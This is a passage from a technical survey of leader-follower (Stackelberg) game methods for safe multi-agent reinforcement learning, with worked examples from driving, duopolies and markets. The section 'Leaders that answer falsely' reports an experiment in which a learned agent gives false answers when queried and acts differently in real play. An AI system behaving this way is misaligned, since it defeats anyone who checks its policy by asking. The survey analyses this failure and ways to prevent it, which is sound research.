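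Zheng and Gu compared CS-MADDPG with Bi-AC and with two constrained methods that do not rank the agents, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. MACPO limits the size of each policy change so that its estimates of reward and cost stay reliable. MAPPO-Lagrangian uses Lagrange multipliers, as CS-MADDPG does.

| Test | Reward | Safety | Other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Very close to MACPO's | Slightly better than MACPO's | CS-MADDPG settled sooner, and the leader usually went first |
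| Racetrack | Several times that of every other method | The other methods did not reach a high safety rate | CS-MADDPG's cars covered longer distances |

The paper and its code repository, SafeRL-Lab's *Safe MARL in Autonomous Driving*, present these results as curves, without a table of values or a measure of variation between runs, so a slight safety advantage at the intersection may not be real.

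The racetrack gap is large enough to be convincing, but the reward and safety results there are not independent, because cars earn reward for as long as they stay on the track. If a crash ends the episode, a car that lasts 200 steps earns four times as much as one that drives equally well but crashes after 50.

Zheng and Gu attribute the racetrack result to the follower knowing the leader's action, which lets it react sooner. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian agents did not get that information, so the test does not show whether the leader gained anything by anticipating the follower's reply. Giving the same input to a method without leader and follower roles would separate the two effects. The faster learning at the intersection may also come from MADDPG's repeated reuse of stored experience, since MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian learn mostly from fresh experience, which usually takes more interaction.

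Neither test combines steering with throttle, so each car chooses only one number at a time. Rounding that number to one of 20 values would give 400 pairs of actions, few enough for CSQ to check. Running CSQ this way on the same two tasks would directly measure what the continuous method loses, but Zheng and Gu do not report this test. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses a leader-follower controller that checks a set of candidate actions for each car.

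### What goes missing without a list of actions

CSQ compares every reply, whereas an actor may stop at a local maximum. An actor also has trouble when the best reply should change abruptly with the leader's action. Suppose an obstacle lies ahead of the follower, which can pass on whichever side the leader leaves free. If the leader drifts left, the follower should steer 5 degrees right, and if the leader drifts right, 5 degrees left. An ordinary network's output changes continuously with its input, so for some leader action in between, the follower steers straight at the obstacle. Training can narrow this range of leader actions but not remove it, and narrowing it makes the reply's slope steeper. If the reply swings from one side to the other within 0.1 degrees of leader steering, the slope is −100, and the leader's gradient includes that slope.

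Critic errors also do more damage in CS-MADDPG than in CSQ. If CSQ's reward estimates are off by at most 0.05, it can rank two actions in the wrong order only when their true values differ by less than 0.1. CS-MADDPG uses the slopes of its critics, which can be badly wrong even when the values are nearly right. An error of $0.05\sin(20a)$ never exceeds 0.05 but changes the slope by as much as 1, enough to reverse the direction of an update. The multiplier also magnifies errors in the cost critic. At $\lambda = 10$, an error of 0.05 in predicted cost has the same effect as an error of 0.5 in predicted reward.

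The same is true of the follower's network, which must get both its reply and the slope of that reply right. If it gives the correct quantity for the duopoly leader's current quantity but has learned a flat response around that point, the leader drifts from 6 units back to 4. The follower learns the slope only by training on different leader actions in similar states. These come from noise added during training and from older versions of the leader in the stored experience.

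A follower's small deviation from its best response can hurt the leader much more than the follower. If firm 2 makes 3.1 units instead of 3 when firm 1 makes 6, firm 2 loses only 0.01 in profit, but the lower price reduces firm 1's profit by 0.6. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a leader's actual payoff against an approximate follower can differ from its payoff against an optimal one, but the paper's guarantees do not bound that difference.

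CSQ also checks the predicted cost of an action pair each time the cars act, whereas CS-MADDPG uses its cost critics and multipliers only to train the actors. A designer could restore some of this protection by evaluating each proposed pair with the cost critics and braking if either predicted cost exceeds its limit. This check would need only two extra evaluations, but it would be no more reliable than the critics.

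Zheng and Gu prove convergence only for CSQ. They do not prove that CS-MADDPG's actors reach an equilibrium or that the trained cars stay within their limits. As in CSQ, the leader in CS-MADDPG commits to one action at a time, so it cannot make the kind of promise that helps the leader in the centipede game.

### A safe average with a dangerous state in it

The multiplier responds to the average predicted cost over a batch, so a low cost in most states can offset a high cost in a few. Suppose one state in ten is a tight merge and the rest are open road with no risk. In the merge, a car sets its throttle $u$ between 0 and 1, receives a reward of $10u$ and collides with probability $u^2$. A collision has a cost of 5, and the limit on expected cost is 0.2.

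| | Limit on the average | Limit in every state |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle in the merge | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Chance of collision in the merge | 40% | 4% |
| Reward in the merge | 6.3 | 2 |
| Expected cost averaged over all states | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The average limit is reached at $0.1 \times 5u^2 = 0.2$, or $u^2 = 0.4$. Because the limit is met, the multiplier settles at about 1.6, even though two merges in five end in a crash. A filter applied in every state, as in CSQ, would require $5u^2 \le 0.2$, or $u^2 \le 0.04$, and cut the risk by a factor of ten.

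A penalty on the average predicted cost is arguably closer than CSQ's filter to the problem that Zheng and Gu posed, but averaging over stored states changes the quantity. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a car that is certain to crash at step 20 has a predicted cost of 0.61 at the start. Averaged over all the states it passes through, the predicted cost is 2.12, because the average gives full weight to the states just before the crash, where the predicted cost is highest. The average can also be too lenient, because adding empty road to the end of every safe episode lowers it without making any merge safer.

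Continuous actions solve one problem with CSQ, whose updates had no fixed point in the earlier example of a car that could drive only fast or slowly. If the car can drive at any speed $u$ between 0 and 1, earning a return of $5u$ at a cost of $0.5u$, a speed of 0.6 meets the cost limit of 0.3 exactly.

Gradient updates still may not settle there. The actor's gradient is $5 - 0.5\lambda$ at every speed, so the car speeds up to 1 while $\lambda$ is below 10. This exceeds the limit, so the multiplier rises. Once it passes 10, the car slows to 0 and stays there until the multiplier falls below 10 again. If the actor adjusts much faster than the multiplier, the car spends about 60% of training at full speed and the rest standing still. Its cost averages 0.3, but the final policy either exceeds the limit or keeps the car still.

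### Counting violations without letting them cancel

Later work closes some of these gaps separately. No method below combines learning from experience with continuous actions for both players, a follower that can have its own goals, and a leader that stays within a limit in every state.

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) counts only the amount by which each episode misses its safety requirement, so a cautious episode cannot offset a dangerous one. The car that alternates between speeds 1 and 0 has an average excess of zero on the ordinary measure, but 0.12 on this one.

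The agent commits to a policy that must stay safe against the worst policy its opponent, the follower, could choose in response. Both can have continuous actions. In one example, a car merges into a busy lane, where hesitating may prompt other drivers to accelerate and block it. Because the agent plans for the worst response, it does not need the follower to act optimally, but it may be needlessly cautious around a driver who is not trying to block it.

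They also show that an ordinary Lagrange multiplier fails in this setting, because the reply that most reduces the agent's reward may not be the one that most reduces its safety. Suppose another driver has two possible replies, and the agent needs a safety score of at least 0.5.

| Other driver's reply | Agent's reward | Agent's safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the lane | 0 | 1 |
| Edges closer | 1 | 0.6 |

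Both replies are safe, so the agent's worst-case reward is 0. With a multiplier of 10, the Lagrangian adds ten times the margin above 0.5 to the reward, giving a total of 5 if the driver blocks and 2 if the driver edges closer. A driver who minimises this total edges closer, so the agent wrongly plans on a reward of 1. Ganguly and colleagues instead subtract a large penalty only when the score falls below the requirement. Neither reply triggers the penalty, so the driver blocks and the agent gets the correct value of 0. CS-MADDPG doesn't have this problem, because one follower network supplies the reply for both the reward and the cost critic, but the problem would arise if a designer wanted its leader to be safe against any follower.

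RHC-UCRL learns a model of how the environment changes and estimates the model's uncertainty. It chooses the agent's policy using the most favourable model consistent with the data, and the opponent's policy using the least favourable. With high probability, total lost reward and total constraint violation provably grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so their averages per episode shrink towards zero.

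The guarantee assumes smooth dynamics, known reward and safety functions, and a model with correct uncertainty estimates. The regret bound includes a constant $C$, greater than 1, raised to the number of steps in an episode. If $C$ is 2, this factor is about a million for a 20-step episode. The safety requirement applies to an expected total over the episode, so individual states can still be dangerous. Each round of the algorithm involves optimisation problems that Ganguly and colleagues call hard to solve directly, and their experiments use a more tractable procedure. They report that this procedure met the safety requirement for almost the entire run, unlike the unconstrained method it builds on.

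### Followers that are only nearly optimal

Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, study a follower that has a cost limit and may never find its exact best response. They define the leader's objective as its average result against whatever policy the follower's training produces, so the objective is well defined even when the follower has several best responses.

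It also removes the sudden drops in the leader's payoff. In the matrix game where the follower switches columns at $p = 1/2$, a follower trained on noisy data sometimes switches a little early and sometimes a little late. The leader's average payoff therefore falls steeply but smoothly near that point, so gradient ascent can find the peak just before the fall. As the follower trains for longer, the bound on how sharply the leader's gradient can change grows, so the leader must take smaller steps.

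The leader needs to know how its choice affects the follower's training, but differentiating every training step would be unwieldy. Saxena and Aggarwal instead draw each reward at random from two values, keeping its average the same. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 0.625 and −2 otherwise. If the leader raises that reward to 0.6, the probability of +2 rises to 0.65. The leader's choice thus affects training only through known probabilities, so the leader can estimate its gradient from which draws tended to precede good results.

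The leader provably reaches a point where its averaged objective is nearly flat, and the follower is close to optimal and close to its limit on average. An error remains if the follower's network cannot represent a good enough policy. Halving both the leader's and the follower's error tolerance multiplies the amount of experience that guarantees these results by 256.

The result does not yet cover continuous steering and throttle because it assumes the follower has a finite set of actions. It also assumes the leader can change the follower's rewards and cost function but not the state transitions, which a leading car changes whenever it moves. Finally, the follower must always have a policy that meets its cost limit with some margin, so the result does not cover a leader so aggressive that it leaves the follower no safe choice.

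Other work addresses only part of the problem. In *TSC*, the method for dense traffic, Zhang and colleagues show that a car's update improves its predicted return if the policies of the cars it follows stay fixed and its critic is accurate. They leave the leaders' optimisation implicit, so the result does not show that leaders and followers converge together. *Beyond Self-Play* (2026) applies the same ordering to continuous motion in traffic simulation, conditioning each agent's decision on those of the agents before it. Zheng and Gu also propose extending CS-MADDPG this way, but they test only two cars.

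Some newer methods change how an agent handles its safety limit but do not assign leader and follower roles. *SafeMPO* (Mattick et al., 2026) first computes an improved policy that is guaranteed to move towards the safe set, then trains a network to copy it. This makes training more stable early on, when a cost critic cannot yet estimate accurately where the limits lie. *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang et al., 2026) combines the return and the constraint into one objective with an adjustable target level. It reports more stable training and better performance than other safe multi-agent methods on simulated particles and robots. Either approach might replace the multipliers in CS-MADDPG, but researchers would have to show that it still works when the safe set depends on a follower's reply.

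### Limits that hold at every step

Controllers that restrict each action directly come closer to CSQ's filter, but they usually need a model of the system. *Reinforcement learning in pursuit-evasion differential game* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a control barrier function, which limits the controller's actions so that the system stays inside a region defined as safe. The pursuer and evader play a zero-sum game among obstacles, but the leader and follower are two parts of the controller. The leader handles safety, and the designers fix it without reference to the follower. They then design the follower, which counters disturbances such as wind, around the leader. This order keeps the follower from undermining the leader, but it offers little guidance on a separate driver with a different goal.

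*A Stackelberg Game Approach for Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis* (2025) models a leader and a follower with separate goals and continuous controls. Each goal is a formula that specifies what must happen and when, such as staying two metres from the other car until reaching the exit. The formula applies to the whole trajectory, so driving safely for part of it cannot make up for a collision. The leader commits to its full sequence of controls, and the follower plans knowing that sequence. This is a planning method, and it requires the leader to know the follower's goal in advance.

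Li, Sojoudi and colleagues, in *The Computation of Approximate Feedback Stackelberg Equilibria*, handle continuous states and actions when one player's permitted actions depend on the other's. They write the game as nested optimisation problems and derive the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe an optimum by balancing the slope of the objective against the slopes of the constraints that bind there. These conditions can represent a follower that has reached a limit. In the duopoly where firm 2 can make at most 2 units, they give the correct slope of zero, unlike the implicit formula. The computed equilibria are approximate and local, so a leader may miss a better commitment far from where the search began.

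## Continuous games in which the follower's response can be computed exactly

In CS-MADDPG, a network has to learn the follower's reply, and its errors mislead the leader. In some games with continuous actions, such as the duopoly, a formula gives the reply exactly. The duopoly is a linear-quadratic game, in which the state changes linearly with the players' actions and each player's cost is quadratic.

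### One step of control

Suppose the state is 10 and both players want it near zero. The leader adds a control $u$ and the follower adds $v$, so the next state is $x' = 10 + u + v$. The leader minimizes $u^2 + x'^2$ and the follower minimizes $v^2 + x'^2$.

The follower sees $u$ before it moves. The derivative of its cost is $2v + 2(10 + u + v)$, which is zero at

$$v = -\frac{10 + u}{2}.$$

The follower therefore removes half of what the leader leaves. The leader's cost becomes $u^2 + (10+u)^2/4$, which is lowest at $u = -2$, and the follower replies with $-4$.

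| | Leader's control | Follower's control | Next state | Leader's cost | Follower's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader moves first | −2 | −4 | 4 | 20 | 32 |
| Simultaneous moves | −3.33 | −3.33 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Both minimise the total cost | −4 | −4 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

Moving first lowers the leader's cost by 2.2 and raises the follower's by 9.8. The leader does less of the work and relies on the follower to make up part of the difference. If the two cooperated, the leader's cost would still be 20, but the follower's would be 20 instead of 32.

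### Adding more steps

If the state starts at $x$ instead of 10, the controls are $-0.2x$ and $-0.4x$, and the costs are $0.2x^2$ and $0.32x^2$. Because these costs are multiples of $x^2$, an earlier step poses the same kind of problem with different coefficients. Suppose the remaining steps will cost the leader $p_1x'^2$ and the follower $p_2x'^2$. Repeating the calculation gives the coefficients one step earlier:

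$$p_1 \leftarrow \frac{k}{1+k}, \qquad p_2 \leftarrow \frac{1+p_2}{(2+p_2)(1+k)^2}, \qquad k = \frac{1+p_1}{(2+p_2)^2}.$$

Starting from zero, the leader's and follower's coefficients are 0.2 and 0.32 for one step, 0.182 and 0.380 for two, and 0.168 and 0.404 in a very long game. The leader's cost therefore falls as the game gets longer, while the follower's rises. In the very long game, from a state of 10, the leader's cost is 16.8 and the follower's is 40.4, whereas each would have a cost of 22.9 if they always moved simultaneously.

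Updates of this kind are Riccati equations. When the state has several components, such as position and speed, the coefficients become matrices, but each step still takes only matrix algebra. Random disturbances don't change this structure. *A Verification Theorem for Stackelberg Stochastic Differential Games in Feedback Information Pattern* (2021) gives Riccati equations for a continuous-time version in which the noise grows with the state and the controls.

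### Threats in a linear game

The recursion above computes what control theorists call a feedback Stackelberg solution, in which the leader commits to one action at a time. As in the centipede game, a leader that can commit to its whole policy may do much better.

In the two-step game starting from a state of 10, the feedback solution gives the leader a cost of 18.2 and the follower a cost of 38.0. The leader could instead commit to doing nothing in the first step and then adding nine times the remaining state in the second. It would then push a remaining state of 1 to 10 before the follower could respond, so the follower chooses a first control of $-9.81$, which leaves a state of only 0.19. The leader's cost falls to 4.0 and the follower's rises to 98.1. Larger multipliers bring the leader's cost arbitrarily close to zero, so no best commitment exists. The leader would not want to carry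 out the threat in the second step, where its best control is $-0.2$ times the state.

Solutions with commitments like this are much harder to compute. In *The Maximum Principle for Global Solutions of Stochastic Stackelberg Differential Games*, Bensoussan, Chen and Sethi (2012) find that the leader's equations in a linear-quadratic game are linear in the open-loop version, where the players do not react to the state, but nonlinear in the closed-loop version. *Closed-Loop Stackelberg Strategy for Linear-Quadratic Leader-Follower Game* (2022) derives an explicit closed-loop strategy that uses one step of memory, and calls the general problem challenging even for linear systems.

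### Learning when the rules can switch

The recursion needs every coefficient of the game. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Linear-Quadratic Stackelberg Differential Games in Regime-Switching Diffusion Models*, learn part of the solution from data. Their game runs in continuous time and can switch at random between regimes, for example when a component fails. With a one-dimensional state, it follows

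$$dx = (Ax + B_1u + B_2v)\,ds + (Cx + D_1u + D_2v)\,dW,$$

where $dW$ is random noise. The leader's running cost is $Q_1x^2 + R_1(u + \theta_1v)^2$ and the follower's is $Q_2x^2 + R_2(v + \theta_2u)^2$. Every coefficient can depend on the regime, and both players know which regime they are in.

Each player draws its control from a probability distribution and receives a bonus for randomness, equal to a temperature $\lambda_i$ times the entropy of that distribution. The best policies are then normal distributions. With no noise in the state, the follower's has

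$$\text{mean } -\theta_2\bar u - \frac{B_2V_2'(x)}{2R_2} \quad\text{and variance } \frac{\lambda_2}{2R_2},$$

where $\bar u$ is the mean of the leader's distribution and $V_2$ is the follower's expected discounted cost, including the bonus. The follower responds only to the leader's mean, so randomising gives the leader no strategic advantage here, unlike in the matrix game. Without the bonus, both players would simply play their means.

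The algorithm alternates between the players, updating the leader's estimated cost function under the current policies, using the formulas to get a new leader policy, and then doing the same for the follower. Hu and colleagues call it partially model-free. It learns the two cost functions in each regime, but it must be given $B_1$, $B_2$, $D_1$ and $D_2$, which determine how the controls affect the state. The policy formulas also contain $C$ and the control costs. The paper describes the learner as a neural network, but in the main test it is a weighted sum of four fixed terms, fitted by least squares. This suits a two-dimensional linear-quadratic game, whose cost functions have exactly that form, but it gives little evidence of how the method would perform on the high-dimensional problems that motivate the paper.

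### What the entropy bonus changes

The game in that test has two regimes. The weights settled after 81 iterations. The leader's costs were higher in the second regime, and the follower's were higher in the first. Both cost functions fell when Hu and colleagues raised the temperatures, and they attribute the drop to exploration finding better policies.

The formulas suggest a simpler explanation. Temperature affects the variance of each policy but not its mean, and in a linear-quadratic game the variance adds only a constant to each cost function. As temperature rises, the reported costs fall because they include a larger bonus, while the players' actual costs rise because randomizing a control gives a higher expected cost than using its mean.

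The last test has one regime, no noise and a one-dimensional state. Without randomisation, its equations have two positive solutions, in which the costs are these multiples of $x^2$:

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| First solution | 0.114 | 0.048 |
| Second solution | 0.172 | 1.628 |

In the second solution, the leader pushes the state away from zero and the follower incurs a large penalty bringing it back. Both players do worse than in the first solution, but neither step of the calculation rules the second out, so computing the follower's response exactly does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. The learning algorithm reached the first solution, and Hu and colleagues credit the entropy bonus with avoiding the second.

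They did not run the algorithm without the bonus, but removing it would not have changed the result. The bonus changes only the constant term, which has zero slope and so does not affect the next policy's mean. From the same start, the coefficients of $x^2$ follow the same sequence at any temperature. The bonus did raise the cost of the leader's controls. At the starting state of 0.1, the leader's cost would be about 0.001 without randomising, and randomising adds about 0.0045.

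The formula behind this test also has an error in the last term of the leader's policy, which contains $B_1$ where the derivation gives $B_2$. Correcting it still leaves two solutions, but the better one then has coefficients of 0.113 and 0.043. The algorithm learned 0.114 and 0.048, which suggests that the program contains the same error.

Hu and colleagues prove that the follower's update never raises its cost when the leader's policy is fixed. They state a matching result for the leader against a fixed follower but omit the proof, and the result cannot hold in general. The leader's update is chosen for a follower that will respond, so it can raise the leader's cost if the follower does not. In the one-step game, if both players start at the Nash controls of $-3.33$ and only the leader moves, to $-2$, the leader's cost rises from 22.2 to 25.8. Even if both results held, they would not prove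 that alternating updates converge.

### When the leader's action limits the follower's

So far, the follower could choose any control. In many games, the leader's action also determines which controls are available to the follower. For example, when one car occupies a gap, another car can't move into it.

Suppose two players share a road of width 1. The leader occupies a width $x$ and the follower a width $y$, with $x + y \le 1$. The leader minimizes $x^2 + y$ and the follower maximizes it, so the game is zero-sum.

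- If the leader moves first, the follower takes all the remaining width, $1 - x$. The leader pays $x^2 + 1 - x$, which is lowest at $x = 1/2$, where it pays 0.75.
- If the follower moves first, it takes the whole road and the leader pays 1.

Without the shared limit, the leader would choose 0, the follower would choose 1, and the leader's loss would be 1 regardless of who moved first. Moving first helps the leader only because the shared limit lets it restrict the follower's choices.

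In zero-sum games without shared limits, by contrast, the order of play often makes no difference. For example, *Zero-Sum Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Sun, Wang and Wen, 2021) finds that the Stackelberg and Nash equilibria of its games are identical. With a shared limit, simultaneous play may not be well defined, because both players could choose 0.8 and break the limit. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2021) therefore treats games with dependent action sets as sequential.

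When the players move simultaneously, the corresponding solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is best given the other's and the follower respects the limit. In the shared-road example, this equilibrium is $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, and the leader's loss is 1. Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald (2024), in *Convex-Concave Zero-Sum Markov Stackelberg Games*, note that the leader's loss is never lower in a generalised Nash equilibrium than in the Stackelberg equilibrium, and that the two sets of equilibria need not overlap.

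The leader's ordinary gradient is wrong even when the follower is at its best response, unlike in an unconstrained zero-sum game. On the shared road, the ordinary gradient of the leader's cost is $2x$, and following it would lead the leader to occupy no width. The correct gradient is $2x - 1$, because each unit of width the leader takes leaves the follower one unit less. The $-1$ comes from the Lagrange multiplier on the follower's limit. This multiplier measures how much the follower would gain from more width, whereas in safe learning it sets the penalty for exceeding a cost limit.

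### Planning with shared limits

*Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* extends this to games with many states. Write $r(s,x,y)$ for the leader's cost in one step, and $g(s,x,y) \ge 0$ for the limits on the follower's action. The paper's solution is the recursive Stackelberg equilibrium, a pair of stationary policies that solves the following problem in every state:

$$v(s) = \min_x \; \max_{y:\, g(s,x,y)\ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,x,y) + \gamma\, v(s')\big].$$

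The limits must hold in every state, including those that play never reaches. An equilibrium exists if costs and limits are continuous, costs are bounded, the action sets are closed and bounded, and the follower always has a permitted action, whatever the leader does.

Under the same conditions, value iteration starting from zero comes within $\epsilon$ of the correct values after

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{r_{\max}}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

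rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is 70 rounds. The guarantee does not require convexity, but it assumes that each round solves the min-max problem exactly in every state, which is NP-hard for arbitrary continuous functions.

Convexity makes that inner problem manageable. Goktas and colleagues call a one-step game convex-concave if it meets the following conditions, in addition to continuity:

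- the leader's cost, after the follower's best permitted reply, is convex in the leader's action;
- the follower's payoff is concave in its own action;
- both players' action sets are convex, and so is the set the follower may choose from after each leader action.

A convex cost curves upwards, so the leader can follow the slope downhill without getting stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest point. The first condition is the hardest to check because it depends on the limits on the actions as well as the payoffs. Suppose both actions lie between −1 and 1, the leader's cost is $0.1x - y^2$, and the follower must match the leader's action exactly. This cost is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, and the limits are straight lines. But after the follower replies, the leader's cost is $0.1x - x^2$, which is lowest at the two ends. A leader that starts at 0.2 and goes downhill ends at 1 with a cost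 of −0.9, although the cost at −1 is −1.1.

For games that meet the conditions, Goktas and colleagues replace planning with gradient steps estimated from sampled play. An inner loop trains the follower and its multipliers, and then the leader takes one step. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of gradient evaluations grows as $1/(\epsilon^2\delta^2)$, where $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are the error tolerances, so halving both tolerances requires about 16 times as many evaluations. The sampling still requires access to the gradients of the reward and the transition probabilities.

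Goktas and colleagues apply the method to reach-avoid problems, in which an agent must reach a target without hitting an obstacle that may move deliberately. They report that the Stackelberg policies were safer and better at reaching the target than Nash policies.

### A market as a test

*Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* tests value iteration on markets in which an imaginary auctioneer leads by setting prices. The buyers together form the follower and decide what to buy and how much to save. Prices determine what each budget can buy, so the leader's action limits the follower's. The payoff is not concave in the buyers' choices, so the gradient method used inside each round is not guaranteed to find the best reply.

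The table gives the gap between the buyers' utilities and the maximum they could have achieved at the computed prices, as a fraction of that maximum.

| Buyers' preferences | Small market, no interest | Larger market, random interest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (goods substitute for each other) | 0.011 | 0.040 |
| Cobb-Douglas (buyers prefer a mix) | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| Leontief (goods useful only in fixed proportions) | 0.056 | 0.463 |

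Leontief utility treats goods as useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so its slope changes abruptly at some points. In the larger market, the value estimates for buyers with this utility still converged and supply nearly matched demand, but the buyers' utility was about 46% below the best achievable. Converged value estimates therefore do not show that the follower is responding well. The paper found the shortfall by computing the best achievable utility separately, which is rarely possible in a driving simulator.

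### What driving and robotics lack

In linear-quadratic games, the follower's best response can be computed exactly because its cost has a single minimum, which varies linearly with the state and the leader's action. Driving violates these assumptions in several ways. Steering and throttle have limits, so the follower's response stops changing once it reaches one. A car's sideways speed depends on the sine of its heading, which is close to linear only for small angles. The cost of a collision jumps at contact, which a quadratic represents poorly because it penalises a near miss almost as much as a light touch.

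The set of safe actions is not convex when a car can safely pass an obstacle on either side, because the average of the two routes hits the obstacle. Neither exact gradients nor more data would change this. Drivers also share some interests, so the convergence guarantee for zero-sum games does not apply.

Li and colleagues note that exact dynamic programming solves linear-quadratic games efficiently, but that the value functions of nonlinear games generally have no formula. Their approximate, local method solved a highway merge even when it started from a trajectory that violated the constraints. The method needs equations for the dynamics and for both drivers' cost functions, however, and a robot working with a person usually has no equation for what the person wants.

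## Followers that must be trained or observed

A leader without an equation for the follower's goals can still learn how the follower responds by training a follower or observing one. In *Oracles & Followers*, Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023) describe what such training must do to reach a Stackelberg equilibrium. They treat the follower as an oracle, which is any procedure that takes a leader policy and returns a best response. The procedure could be a formula, a search or a full training run.

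The oracle must finish finding the follower's best response to each leader policy, and the leader's reward must come only from play against that response. Some earlier methods stopped training the follower too soon, and others rewarded the leader while the follower was still learning. Gerstgrasser and Parkes tested the effect of early rewards in a game where two players want to eat together but prefer different restaurants. They gave the follower a very small reward for going to the leader's favourite, so it was slow to learn to go there. A leader that earned rewards during this period did not reliably learn to insist on its favourite. A designer whose followers are people may still want to count rewards from this period, because people also need time to adjust.

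### Questions before play

An oracle can learn about the leader by querying it with observations and recording its actions. When the leader uses reinforcement learning, Gerstgrasser and Parkes put these queries at the start of each of the leader's episodes. The leader receives no reward during the queries. The follower then settles on its response, and the two play the actual game.

Hiding the questions and letting the leader face a follower that already knows its best response would be simpler but can fail. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove this with a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. The players repeat the game below, and each sees only the other's previous move. The leader's payoff comes first.

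| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader cooperates** | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Leader defects** | −1, −3 | −3, −2 |

In a single round, defecting raises the follower's payoff by 1 and lowers the leader's by 1. The leader's best policy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the follower's last move. Against this policy, a follower that always defects gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round. It does better by always cooperating, which gives it −1 and the leader 0 per round.

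Suppose a leader using ordinary Q-learning faces a follower that best-responds at once. If the leader plays tit-for-tat, the follower cooperates, so the leader never retaliates and learns nothing about retaliation. If the leader reacts to the follower's moves in any other way, the follower defects every round. Retaliating then earns the leader −3, while cooperating earns −2. Since the leader sees defection only in these cases, it learns not to retaliate and ends up with −2 per round. Backward induction fails in a similar way in the centipede game, where continuing at $s_3$ looks like a loss because its benefit comes earlier.

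Asking the leader questions at the start of the episode lets the learning algorithm connect a threat with its benefit. Suppose the leader cooperates after cooperation, and the oracle asks what it does after a defection. If the leader answers "defect", ten rounds of cooperation follow, worth 0 to the leader, whereas "cooperate" leads to ten rounds of defection, worth −20. Evolutionary methods don't need the questions because they compare the total returns of whole policies.

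With the questions included, the leader faces an ordinary single-agent problem with some hidden information. The best policy in that problem is a Stackelberg equilibrium policy, but a neural network isn't guaranteed to find it.

### One follower for every leader

Nested training normally retrains the follower each time the leader changes. Gerstgrasser and Parkes instead train one follower to respond to many leaders. Their contextual follower receives the leader's answers as an input, called the context, alongside its usual observation.

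The experiments used 12 two-by-two games, each repeated for ten rounds. Both players remember only the previous round, so a player can face five situations: the first round and the four possible combinations of previous moves. A deterministic leader has one fixed move for each situation, so there are only $2^5 = 32$ such leaders.

Training has two phases. The follower first plays against a different random leader in each episode, until it can respond well to any set of answers. Its weights then stay fixed while the leader learns. Each leader episode takes 15 steps, five for the questions and ten for the game. The method saves samples because what the follower learns against one leader also helps it respond to others.

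In the centipede game, the questions would cover $s_1$ and $s_3$. A leader that answers "continue" to both would get 2, whereas backward induction gives it 1. To get 2.67, the leader would have to give more than one answer per state, because a single answer shows an action but not the probability with which the leader chooses it.

### Leaders that answer falsely

The method works only if the leader plays the way it answered when questioned. To show why, Gerstgrasser and Parkes gave the leader an extra input that distinguished questions from real play. They used the standard prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

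The leader learned to answer as if it played tit-for-tat, but to defect throughout the actual game. The follower cooperated because it chose its actions based on those answers. The leader's payoff rose from −1 to 0 per round, but this is not a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the follower responds to a policy the leader does not use. A follower that learned from the actual games would start defecting, and the leader would get −2.

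A leader without memory cannot answer questions one way and act another if the questions look identical to real situations. Even a step counter among its inputs would let it tell them apart. If the leader has memory, designers can clear it after each question, or penalise the leader for acting differently in play.

### Samples and limits

Gerstgrasser and Parkes compare their method with two others. PPO+Q-learn trains a new Q-learning follower within each leader episode, and the Good Shepherd uses an evolutionary search over leader policies.

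| Method | Steps of play | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual follower | About 50,000 | At or near the optimum in all 12 games |
| PPO+Q-learn | 500,000 at the earliest | Well short of the optimum in most harder games after 2 million |
| Good Shepherd | 1.28 billion | At or near the optimum |

The Good Shepherd figure is the length of training used for its reported results, and the method may have converged much earlier. The figure for the contextual follower is meant to include both phases, but the listed settings give the first phase alone 500 batches of 100 steps, or 50,000 steps, so the true total may be higher. Even twice that total would be well below PPO+Q-learn's.

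They also tried a harder environment, a two-player version of *Space Invaders* in which players need bullets to shoot. Only the seller receives bullets, up to five per episode, and it can use them or offer them to the buyer. Hitting an alien earns the seller 0.1 and the buyer 1. Prices can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Since some shots miss, a bullet is worth slightly less than 1 to the buyer, so a seller that leads should charge 0.75. A buyer that leads should refuse to pay more than 0.25. The method learned the optimal behaviour in both cases.

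The players see the game's images, but the follower's context covers only the leader's trading decisions, which come from a short list. A driving policy would be much harder to describe. With ten speeds, ten positions and five actions, the follower would need 100 answers, one for each combination of speed and position, to distinguish $5^{100}$ possible leader policies. With continuous observations, no finite list of answers would be complete. Gerstgrasser and Parkes suggest using a network with memory to infer the leader's policy from its behaviour, but do not test this.

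### Two drones that learn in turn

A short list of questions also cannot describe a large model that processes images. In *CoNav-UAV*, two drones search a simulated city for buildings that match a written description. The leader flies high and chooses possible targets with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The follower flies low, and a 7-billion-parameter model steers it to each target.

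The leader's weights are frozen and only the written advice in its prompt changes, so it cannot be trained by differentiating through the follower's response. Querying the follower's best response is also impractical, because the follower, a 7-billion-parameter model, would have to be fine-tuned again for each query.

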